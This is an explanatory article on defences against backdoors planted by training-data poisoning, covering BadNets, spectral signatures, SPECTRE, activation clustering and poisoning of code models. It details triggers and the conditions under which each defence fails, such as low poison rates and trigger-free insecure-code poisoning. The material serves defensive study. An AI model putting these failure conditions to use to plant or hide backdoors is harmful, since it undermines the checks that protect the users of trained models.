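# Spectral, activation and pruning defences against neural network backdoors, and their limits in reinforcement learning

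## What is a backdoor, and what can a defender see?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network, usually during training. The network behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or event that only the attacker knows, it does what the attacker wants. Researchers first planted backdoors in deep networks in 2017, and the first defences appeared the year after. Three of them, spectral signatures, activation clustering and fine-pruning, examine the network's internal activations. All three were designed for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers have since tried the same ideas on reinforcement learning agents, which learn to act by collecting rewards.

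### The stop sign

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained an object-detection network on American traffic images to distinguish stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Trained on the original images, the network averaged 90.0% accuracy over the three classes. The researchers then made poisoned examples, which are training examples altered to plant a backdoor. These were pictures of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom, labelled as speed-limit signs. A network trained on both the original and poisoned images averaged 89.3% accuracy on normal signs, but it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. To test the backdoor outside the dataset, the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network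 classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A normal test would not have caught this backdoor. People check a classifier by counting its correct answers on a test set, a collection of labelled examples not used in training. Here the test set is a sample of ordinary road signs. None of its stop signs has a yellow square, so the test doesn't measure how the network classifies stop signs that do.

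The small fall in accuracy is not much of a clue either, because the user has no clean network to compare with. Gu and colleagues assume a user who accepts any network that reaches some target accuracy. With a picture of a flower as the trigger, their backdoored network averaged 90.2%, slightly better than the clean one, while mislabelling 93.7% of the triggered stop signs. Averages can hide a larger drop in one class. With the yellow square, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but only someone with the clean network's figures would notice. A tester could try stickers of their own, but the attacker can choose any pattern, and in a companion experiment on handwritten digits one bright pixel in the corner was enough.

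### Layers, neurons and weights

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. What comes out is the neuron's activation. For a whole layer *i* the calculation is

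aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ is the list of activations in the layer, wᵢ its weights, bᵢ its biases and φ the non-linear function. The first list, a₀, is the input itself, for instance the pixel values of an image. A common choice of φ turns every negative number into zero and leaves the rest alone, so on a given input many neurons output exactly zero. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call such neurons dormant. The final layer produces one probability per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest.

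The vector of activations in one layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger and more abstract features, so researchers usually look at a late layer to learn how a network treats an input.

During training, an algorithm measures the error between the network's outputs and the correct labels, and adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce it. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. A defender with the model file can therefore read the weights directly, but needs to run the network on some input to see the activations.

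Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on new data, used to adapt an existing network to a related task. It does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for recognising American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The resulting network had 74.9% accuracy on normal Swedish signs, against 72.7% for one retrained from a clean American network. When the trigger was added to the images, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network's fell only to 70.2%.

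A backdoor usually has to share the network's weights with the normal task. A second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first would be the easiest design, but the attacker usually can't add one because the user decides how many layers and neurons there are. In one of the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a late layer that were active only when the trigger was present. They could identify these neurons by comparing activations on triggered and normal images because they had chosen the trigger, which a defender doesn't know.

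### Measuring an attack

A backdoored classifier's clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. For the yellow square, clean accuracy was 89.3% and the attack success rate was 90.3%.

When measuring attack success, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, leave out images that already belong to the attacker's target class. If that class is "speed limit", a speed-limit sign with a sticker that is classified as "speed limit" is not evidence that the attack worked. Some attackers have no target class and only want the model to make mistakes. For that case, Liu and colleagues define attack success as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones.

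A defence has to lower the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy high. Either is easy to do alone. For example, a network that answers "warning sign" to everything has an attack success rate of zero on the stop-sign attack. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that clean accuracy often goes unreported. At AI conferences, papers reported attack success rates for about 65% of defences but clean accuracy for only 48%. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%.

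The poison rate, written ε, measures the attacker's effort as the fraction of poisoned examples in a set of training examples. That set can be a single class or the whole dataset, so the same attack can have two different rates. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added 250 poisoned examples to one class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. This was 5% of the class and about 0.5% of the whole dataset. The trained networks kept a clean accuracy of 92–93%, the same as without poison, and put close to 90% of triggered images in the attacker's class.

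### Who trained the network?

What a defender can look at depends mostly on who did the training.

In the first case, the defender trains the network on data from someone else. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) study this case in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, where the attacker may be a malicious data curator, a crowdsourcing worker or any compromised source. Such an attacker can alter some of the examples and their labels, but cannot tamper with the training process or the finished network. Some attackers leave the labels correct, which makes the poisoned examples harder to spot by eye. The defender has the full dataset and controls both the training and the resulting network, but doesn't know which examples are poisoned, or whether any are, and may have no trustworthy data to compare them with. Researchers still study much the same case.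 *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes that the defender has full control of training but no additional samples.

Now suppose the defender receives a finished model from an untrusted trainer. Training is expensive, so a user may send data and a network design to a cloud provider and get weights back, or download a trained network from a public repository. The attacker is now the trainer and has far more freedom. Liu and colleagues allow this attacker to add any number of poisoned examples, change the training procedure, or set weights by hand. The defender has the network and, in their account, a private set of validation examples that the attacker has never had. A user who outsourced the training may also still have the original data, but it won't help find the poison, because the trainer kept the poisoned examples or, if it edited the weights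 directly, never needed any.

Guo and colleagues call these two cases partial control and full control, from the attacker's point of view. For the defender, I would distinguish them by the triggers instead.

A defender who trains on poisoned data unknowingly has inputs that contain the trigger, and can run them through the network and examine the activations. A defender who receives a finished model normally has no such inputs, so the backdoor stays inactive in every test. Most published defences still address the finished model. Of those that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% act after training, 33% during it, and fewer than 5% before it.

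### Kinds of access

Six kinds of access come up again and again in the literature on defences.

| Access | What it allows | Defender trains on supplied data | Defender receives a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Inspecting and removing single examples | Yes, poison included | No, not the set that the trainer used |
| Reading activations | Recording what each neuron outputs for a given input | Yes | Yes, with the model file |
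| Reading weights | Examining the network without any input | Yes | Yes, with the model file |
| Changing weights | Deleting neurons, fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, with the model file |
| Clean data | Observing or retraining the network on inputs free of triggers | Often none | Usually a modest validation set |
| Queries only | Submitting inputs and seeing outputs | Always possible | All that remains if the model runs on someone else's server |

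Reading and changing are separate permissions. An auditor may be free to inspect a company's model and have no right to alter it.

Papers often reduce the list to "white-box" and "black-box", but they define "white-box" differently. For Guo and colleagues, a white-box defender can see weights and activations. *STEP* (2026), a paper on backdoors in audio models, reserves the term for defenders who also have the training data, and calls those with only the model's internals grey-box. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, apply it to defenders with internals, training data or both. Someone who downloads a network and deletes a few of its neurons is therefore a grey-box defender in *STEP* but a white-box defender in the other two papers, so it is safer to name the access itself. "Black-box" is less ambiguous and generally means that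 the defender can only query the model.

Defenders take clean data for granted more easily than anything else they need. Clean data means examples, or for an agent an environment, that the defender trusts to contain no trigger. Abad and colleagues describe a clean holdout set as a standard assumption in the field, but think it unrealistic to expect clean training data for a model from a public repository. A defender could more plausibly obtain similar examples from the same kind of source. Chen and colleagues object to the effort of checking data by hand, and point to earlier defences that needed between 10,000 and 60,000 trusted examples for a task as simple as recognising handwritten digits.

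### From labels to actions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, for example a camera image of the road, and takes an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The function that picks the action is the policy, here a neural network that gives a probability to each possible action. A run from start to finish is an episode, the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, and the total reward is the return. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that accelerates at a red light, receives a negative reward, and adjusts its policy to avoid doing so again. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and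 maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86 (from the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

In online learning, the agent gathers experience by interacting with the environment, typically with its latest policy, and uses it to improve that policy. In offline learning, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns from a fixed dataset that some other policy collected earlier, and interacts with the environment only after training. Offline learning is attractive where trial and error is slow or dangerous, as in healthcare or driving. But it recreates the problem of supplied data, since almost anyone can contribute a dataset to an open-source community, as Gong and colleagues point out. Unlike a classifier's training examples, the entries have no correct label, only an action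 that some policy took and the reward that followed, and successive entries depend on one another.

*BehaviorGuard* (2026) defines a backdoored policy as one that acts almost like a clean policy on normal inputs and shifts to the attacker's chosen behaviour when the trigger appears. The trigger can be a patch in a single image, as with the stop sign, or a sequence of events spread over several steps. Since there are no correct labels to count, researchers often measure the damage using the agent's return, which is the reward it collects. They compare how much it collects without the trigger and how much it loses when the trigger appears.

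## How do spectral signatures find poisoned training examples?

A defender who trains on supplied data already has the poisoned examples among the training examples. Tran and colleagues find them by comparing how the trained network represents the examples within each class. Suppose an attacker has added pictures of planes that contain a trigger and are labelled "bird". The network learns to recognise the real birds by features such as beaks, and the planes by the trigger, because little else in a picture of a plane points to "bird". The late layers therefore represent the two groups differently. If this difference is large enough, it is the largest source of variation within the class, and a standard calculation from linear algebra finds it.

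### The algorithm

The defender needs the training data, the network's activations and an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, but no clean data. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way, backdoor included.
2. Take all n examples with one label, run them through the network, and record the representation R(xᵢ) of each in a late layer with d neurons.
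3. Compute the average representation R̂ and subtract it from each of the others. Stack the results into a matrix M with n rows and d columns.
4. Find v, the top right singular vector of M.
5. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

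The defender uses the first network only to obtain representations, and then discards it.

The factor of 1.5 is a safety margin, but it means that some clean data is removed too. If the defender assumes 250 poisoned images in a class of CIFAR-10, step 6 removes 375 images, at least 125 of them clean. Across all ten classes, the procedure removes 3,750 images, about 7.5% of the dataset, to eliminate 250 poisoned ones. A defender who knew which class the attacker had chosen could remove images from that class alone. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, point out that the original evaluation assumed this knowledge.

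### What is a top singular vector?

If the layer had only two neurons, each representation would be a point on a sheet of paper, and a class would be a cloud of points. If we draw a straight line through the centre of the cloud and move each point to the nearest place on the line, the variance measures how widely the moved points are spread. For a cigar-shaped cloud, the variance is larger along its length than across it. The top singular vector is an arrow of length 1 along the line with the largest variance.

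The same approach works with thousands of neurons. The second singular vector is the direction of largest variance at right angles to the first, and each later vector is the direction of largest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Statisticians call these directions principal components, and some later papers call the method of Tran and colleagues the "PCA defence", after principal component analysis.

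The variance of the representations along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu, where Σ is their covariance matrix. The top singular vector of the centred matrix M is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the variance along it. The eigenvalues of Σ are called its spectrum, which is where the term "spectral signature" comes from.

The dot product in step 5 gives an example's position on the line, measured from the class average. Squaring it removes the sign, which is arbitrary because v could equally well point the other way.

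### How poison changes the covariance

Call the mean of the clean representations μ_D and their covariance Σ_D. For the poisoned ones, write μ_W and Σ_W. Let Δ = μ_D − μ_W be the difference between the two means, and ε the share of the class that is poisoned. The mean of the whole class is then

μ_F = (1 − ε)μ_D + εμ_W

If a fraction ε of a class's examples is poisoned, and Δ is the clean mean minus the poisoned mean, then the clean mean differs from the class mean by εΔ and the poisoned mean differs from it by −(1 − ε)Δ. Because ε is small, the poisoned mean lies much farther from the class mean than the clean mean does.

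Each group's spread around the class mean has two parts, its own covariance and a term for its distance from that mean. For the clean group the sum is Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ, and for the poisoned group it is Σ_W + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ. The matrix ΔΔᵀ adds variance along Δ and none at right angles to it. Weighting the groups by their shares gives the covariance of the class:

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last coefficient follows from (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε).

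So poison adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ, the direction that separates the two groups. Suppose the variance within each group is at most σ² in every direction. Then the total variance in any direction perpendicular to Δ is also at most σ², and if the added variance is much larger than that, the top singular vector must point roughly along Δ.

Tran and colleagues turn this into a lemma. If

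‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then there is a threshold t such that less than a share ε of the clean examples lie farther than t from the class mean along v, and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples lie closer than t. They call two such groups ε-spectrally separable.

The proof first shows that, under the condition, (v · Δ)² is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², so most of the distance between the means remains after projection onto v. It then applies Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for distributions of any shape, to show that along any direction at most a share ε of a group lies more than σ/√ε from the group's own mean. Two groups therefore barely overlap if their means are far apart compared with σ/√ε. Tran and colleagues call the constants somewhat arbitrary, and their version for a finite dataset uses 10 instead of 6.

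The squared distance that the lemma requires is inversely proportional to the poison rate, so it doubles if an attacker halves the number of poisoned examples.

### A worked example

If both groups have variance σ² = 1 in every direction, the poison rate is 0.1 and the means are 8 apart, then the squared distance between the means is 64, just above the required 6 × 1/0.1 = 60.

The extra variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 64 = 5.76, which brings the class's variance along Δ to 6.76. The variance in every other direction is 1, so v points exactly along Δ. The clean mean is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 from the class mean, and the poisoned mean is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from it. A typical clean example therefore scores about 0.8² ≈ 0.6, and a typical poisoned one about 7.2² ≈ 52.

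Individual examples scatter around these values. A threshold at a distance of 4 (a score of 16) lies 3.2 standard deviations from each mean. If both groups follow a bell curve, fewer than one example in a thousand falls on the wrong side of the threshold. In a class of 1,000, the defender removes the 150 examples with the highest scores, which include nearly all of the 100 poisoned examples and about 50 clean ones.

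The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the means are 5 apart, the squared distance is 25, less than half of what the lemma requires. The extra variance is still 2.25, so v still points along Δ. A threshold halfway between the groups is 2 standard deviations from each mean, and about 2% of either group falls on the wrong side, well under the 10% the definition allows. The lemma requires a larger distance because it covers distributions of every shape.

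The calculation isn't specific to attacks, though. If a tenth of the clean images in the class "bird" were penguins, and the network represented them very differently from the rest, the penguins would add the same kind of term to the covariance and get the high scores. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, including Mądry, proved more generally that without assumptions about the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature.

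### The tests on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. They chose eight pairs of source and target classes, four by hand and four at random, such as planes labelled as birds and ships labelled as frogs. The trigger was a single coloured pixel, a small X or a small L. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the target class, which they call poison rates of 5% and 10%. They measured attack success on 1,000 test images from the source class with the trigger added.

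A network trained on clean data also misclassifies some of these images as the target class, so a perfect defence would reduce these errors to the level in the table's final column.

| Attack | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane to bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Plane to bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
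| Car to cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Car to cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ship to frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Ship to frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Cat to horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Cat to horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

In the worst case, the defence left 57 of 250 poisoned images in place, almost a quarter, and the new network still had practically no backdoor. So the defender only has to remove enough poisoned examples that the rest no longer plant the backdoor. Across all the ResNet runs, attack success after the defence was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a clean network. Accuracy on normal images stayed between 92% and 93%, so losing some clean training images did no visible harm. A second type of network, VGG, gave similar results with 500 poisoned images. With 250, many of the attacks on it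 failed to plant a backdoor even before the defence was applied.

The table also shows that the most poisoned examples remained after filtering for the weakest attack, and none remained for the strongest. This fits the explanation above that a network gives triggered images very distinctive representations only if it has learned the trigger thoroughly.

Singular values measure the spread along each singular vector, and poisoning the bird class added a new largest one. The three largest values for clean birds were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. With the poisoned planes included, they were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130, so the old first and second values had grown slightly and moved to second and third place. The cat class changed in the same way. Its largest value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, and the second largest was then 1,031.

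These figures also allow a rough check of the lemma's condition. The planes shifted the mean of the bird class by 6.2. If 500 of the 5,500 images were planes, the means of the planes and the clean birds were eleven times as far apart, about 68, which gives a squared distance of about 4,600. The largest singular value for clean birds corresponds to a variance of 1,194²/5,000 ≈ 285, so the lemma requires a squared distance of roughly 6 × 285 × 11 ≈ 19,000, about four times the actual one. Yet with 500 poisoned planes, the method never left more than 7 of them. The lemma therefore explains why the method can work but doesn't predict where it stops working on real networks.

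#### Mixed classes

If clean examples differ a lot among themselves, their own variance could hide the poison. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and ran attacks that labelled cars as pets or pets as cars. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs with cars labelled as pets, and left at most 6 in the eight runs with pets labelled as cars. Attack success fell from about 90% or more to 0.3% or less in all sixteen runs. This is still a fairly mild test, because a late layer of the network probably represents cats and dogs as more similar to each other than to cars.

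#### Pixels and simpler scores

The same calculation fails on the images themselves. A one-pixel trigger hardly changes a picture, while ordinary pictures of birds vary in background, colour and pose, so the poison adds far too little variance to detect. Training often includes random flips and shifts, which move the trigger, but the method failed on raw pixels even without them. The trigger becomes detectable only after the network has learned to rely on it and so amplifies it from layer to layer.

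Simpler scores computed from the representations don't work well either. Tran and colleagues tried the length of each representation vector and its projection onto a random direction. The lengths of poisoned and clean representations differed somewhat but overlapped too much to separate the groups.

The choice of layer matters less, since the method worked on many of the later layers. The published results come from the second-to-last residual unit (a block of layers in a ResNet) because the method removed the most poisoned images there on average. A defender couldn't choose a layer that way without already knowing which images are poisoned.

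### When the clean data vary more than the poison

The worked example had the same variance in every direction, unlike real representations. Suppose the clean birds have a variance of 25 in one direction perpendicular to Δ, perhaps because some are in flight and others are sitting. The poison still produces a variance of 6.76 along Δ, but the top singular vector now points along the direction with a variance of 25. Both groups have the same average position in that direction, so the scores don't separate them. *Checkerboard*, a 2026 paper on a newer attack, notes that the method then removes clean examples that are merely unusual.

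Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this happens often. They repeated the one-pixel attack, with trucks labelled as deer, and varied the number of poisoned images. Each defence removed 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned.

| Poisoned images added | Attack success, no defence | Poisoned images removed, original method | Attack success after | Poisoned images removed, SPECTRE | Attack success after |
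|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the original method removed only clean ones, and the backdoor in the new network was stronger than before.

The original method did much worse here than in the experiments of Tran and colleagues, where at most 57 of 250 poisoned images were left. It also did poorly with larger amounts of poison. Hayase and colleagues tried nine other pairs of classes with 500 poisoned images each, and the original method brought attack success below 5% in only three of them and left it above 35% in the other six. They trained each network only once, so chance may explain part of any single result, but it is unlikely to explain six failures in nine. The original method's success seems to depend a good deal on which classes the attacker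 picks.

Their own defence, SPECTRE, corrects for the uneven variance of the clean data before it looks for outliers. In the example, dividing positions along the direction with variance 25 by the standard deviation, 5, would reduce that variance to 1. The direction of Δ, with variance 6.76, would then have the largest variance again. Statisticians call this rescaling whitening. To do it properly, the defender needs the covariance of the clean data alone, but has only the mixture of clean and poisoned data. SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean mean and covariance with methods from robust statistics, which give nearly correct answers even when an adversary has corrupted a small share of the data.

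Robust estimates need many examples, on the order of d²/ε² for d dimensions. The representations had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only 5,000 clean images, so SPECTRE first reduces the data to the top k singular directions. A small k can lose the direction that separates the poison, and a large k makes the estimate unreliable. With k fixed at 20, the defence removed 76.5% of the poison on average, but none in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues try many values of k and keep the one that gives the class the highest average outlier score after whitening. This removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case.

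The outlier score is also new. After whitening, the poison sometimes stands out in one direction and sometimes in several, so neither the projection onto the top singular vector nor the overall length of the vector is reliable by itself. SPECTRE uses a weighted combination, the quantum entropy score, which counts every direction but gives more weight to those with more variance. For a whitened representation h, it is

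τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1))

where Σ is the covariance of the whitened class, ‖Σ‖ its largest eigenvalue, I the identity matrix and Tr(Q) the sum of Q's diagonal entries. With α = 0 every direction counts equally, and as α grows the score approaches the squared projection onto the top singular vector. In one test with 500 poisoned images, the projection alone left 118 of them in the data even after whitening. The combined score with α = 4 left none.

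SPECTRE also finds the target class by choosing the one with the highest average score. It picked the right class in every experiment where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time without a defence. It still needs an estimate of the poison rate, both for the robust statistics and for deciding how many examples to remove.

In the nine further pairs of classes, SPECTRE reduced the one-pixel attack's success rate to 7.5% or less, with either 500 or 125 poisoned images. It was less effective when the attacker divided the poisoned images among three trigger pixels. In one such case, with 500 poisoned images, the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time after the defence. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in the hard cases the network merges clean and poisoned representations at an earlier layer than the one they examined.

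The simple score is still used. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the projection onto the top singular vector as one part of a defence for federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. It flags examples that score far above the class average, instead of removing a fixed number.

### More than one singular vector: models of code

Models that read or write computer code are an obvious place to use spectral signatures, because they learn mostly from public repositories, to which anyone can contribute. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi were the first to try the method there. Their models produced a sequence of words, such as a name for a piece of code, instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so the data had no natural split by label. It was also unclear which layer to use. As with images, raw inputs (here, counts of the words in each program) didn't separate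 the poison, and neither did the network's first-layer representation of each word. In one type of model, the output of the encoder, the part that reads the program, separated poisoned from clean examples well. In another it didn't, and they had to use vectors from the attention mechanism, which selects the parts of the input that matter for each output word.

Triggers in code can vary in wording and structure, and their trace may extend over several directions, so one singular vector was not enough either. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore scored examples on the top k singular vectors together. Later studies of code models mostly copied the same settings, using k = 10 and removing a share of examples equal to 1.5 times the poison rate.

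Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether that setting is a good one in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. The task was to summarise Python functions in a sentence, and the backdoor made the model describe any function with the trigger as safe. They created nine attacks by combining three kinds of trigger with poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Against each attack they tried 28 versions of the defence, combining seven values of k from 1 to 50, representations from two code models, and removal of 10% or 15% of the data. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

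By their count, the usual setting was not the best in six of the nine cases, though in one of those six it already reduced attack success to zero. Some differences were very large. Against a trigger with random variations at a poison rate of 5%, attack success was still 100% with the usual setting and 4.29% with the best one. When the poison rate was 10%, attack success with the same kind of trigger was still 99% even with the best setting.

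The best number of singular vectors depended on the poison rate. At a rate of 1%, attack success averaged 97.8% when the defence used fewer than 10 vectors and 10.8% when it used 10 or more. This may be because the extra variance in the covariance formula, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², shrinks as the poison rate falls. The direction that separates the poison then ranks below directions in which clean code varies more, so a defender needs more vectors to include it. Le and colleagues also conclude that fewer vectors are better at high poison rates, but the evidence for this is thin. Attack success averaged 75.9% with fewer than 10 vectors and 82.2% with 10 or more at a rate of 5%, and 90.1% and 91.7% at 10%, but the margins of error were larger than these differences.

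A defender can't easily use this advice, because the right setting depends on the poison rate, which only the attacker knows. Le and colleagues suggest comparing the model's test score with published results for the same task. If the test data contain as much poison as the training data, a heavily poisoned model scores far higher because it reproduces the attacker's sentence perfectly. Their models' score for matching the reference summaries rose from 17.7 to about 26 at a poison rate of 10%, but hardly changed at 1%.

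They also found that researchers have been comparing settings by a poor measure. Retraining a model for each setting takes a lot of computation, so many studies report only the share of poisoned examples that the defence removes. This was only weakly related to attack success after retraining, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The share of the remaining data that is clean was much more strongly related, at 0.76. That agrees with the CIFAR-10 results, where the outcome depended on whether enough poison remained to plant the backdoor again. Researchers can use both measures to compare defences, but calculating them requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so a defender can't use them to check whether a defence has worked.

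All these versions look for a trace that poisoned examples have in common because they share a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested an attack without a trigger, which replaces secure code in the training data with insecure code that does the same job. Spectral signatures failed to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

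## How does inspecting activations reveal a backdoor?

A network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. It recognises an ordinary speed-limit sign by its features, but gives a stop sign with the attacker's sticker the same label because it detects stop-sign features together with the sticker. Chen and colleagues look for this difference in the activations of the last hidden layer. Their method, activation clustering, needs no clean data, and neither does spectral signatures. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and tests whether one of them is poison, whereas spectral signatures removes a fixed number of examples from each class.

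### From activations to clusters

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the examples by the label the network gives them, which for training data is nearly always the label in the dataset.
4. Within each group, reduce the activations to ten numbers per example, using independent component analysis.
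5. Split the group into two clusters with an algorithm called k-means.
6. Test whether either cluster is poisoned.

Step 4 reduces the number of dimensions because, in a space with thousands of them, all pairs of points tend to be about equally far apart, and an algorithm that groups nearby points works badly. Independent component analysis looks for directions along which the data vary independently. Chen and colleagues found that these directions worked better than principal components, and that using six or fourteen of them gave about the same results as using ten.

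K-means starts with two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats this until nothing changes. In this way it looks for the clusters C₁ and C₂, with averages μ₁ and μ₂, that minimise the total squared distance

Σ‖a − μ₁‖² (over a in C₁) + Σ‖a − μ₂‖² (over a in C₂)

Detection on handwritten digits worked better with activations from only the last hidden layer than with earlier layers included. Earlier layers respond to edges and strokes, which poisoned and clean images share, so these layers probably add noise.

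### The original results

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and one text dataset. In MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, they poisoned every class with images of the preceding digit. For example, some 9s carried the trigger and the label 0. In LISA, which contains American traffic signs, they repeated the attack that causes stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs. In film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, they added a fixed signature to some positive reviews and labelled them negative.

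With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the two clusters correctly separated 99.97% of images into poisoned and clean. The F1 score, which is high only if most flagged examples are poisoned and most poisoned examples are flagged, was 99.96%. Both figures were 100% on the traffic signs and the film reviews.

The same clustering applied to the pixels of the digits was right for only 58.6% of images, with an F1 score of 15.8%, presumably because the clusters followed differences in handwriting. When a third of each class was poisoned, the F1 score rose to 86.4%, but clustering the pixels still did much worse than clustering the activations. As with spectral signatures, most of the separation comes from the trained network.

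In all of these tests, at least about 10% of a class was poisoned. On the traffic signs, the researchers couldn't plant a working backdoor at 10% or below, so they used 15% and 33%. The results therefore don't show how well the clusters separate when poison is scarce, which is when spectral signatures had the most trouble.

Clustering might split a class into its natural subgroups instead of separating poisoned images from clean ones. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The clusters still separated poisoned from clean correctly for 99.9% of images. They also tested the class of warning signs, which includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights. They poisoned it with both stop signs and speed-limit signs, and clustering separated the poisoned images without error.

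The proposed explanation is that a network learns only the distinctions that training requires. It must still tell ordinary 4s from 7s, so a 4 with a trigger is still represented much like other 4s. It does not need to tell a 7 from an 8 when they share a label. A plot of the activations fits this explanation, since the poisoned images lay near the ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another.

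### Which clusters are poisoned?

K-means returns two clusters even when a class contains no poisoned data, so the defender needs a way to tell whether the split indicates poisoning. Chen and colleagues propose three tests.

The most reliable is exclusionary reclassification. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the examples that were left out. If they are genuine, the new network should give most of them their original label. If they are poisoned, it has never learned to connect the trigger with that label, so it should mostly recognise them as what they are. The score is

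l / p

where l is the number of removed examples that get their original label, and p the number that get the most common other label. A score below 1 counts as poisoned.

In one example, 9s made up 15% of the class for the digit 0. K-means put 15% of the images in one cluster and 85% in the other. The new network classified 90% of the removed cluster as 9 and 1% as 0, which gives a score of 1/90, or about 0.01. The defender also learns from the test which class the poison came from. When the class contained no poison, k-means split it 47 to 53, and the new network classified 96% of the removed images as 0. The published score is 15.18, although a share of 96% would imply a score above 20. Both values are far above 1.

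The other two tests avoid retraining, which takes a lot of compute. One compares cluster sizes. K-means almost always put poisoned and clean examples in different clusters, so if 15% of a class is poisoned, one cluster should contain about 15% of the examples. Clean classes tend to split more evenly. A defender who assumes that an attacker can poison at most a certain share of a class can treat any cluster below that share as suspect.

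The remaining test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. If a is an example's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the other cluster, the example's score is (b − a) / max(a, b). The silhouette score is the average over all examples. It is close to 1 for two tight, distant clusters and close to 0 if k-means has split a single cluster in two. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, based on their experiments.

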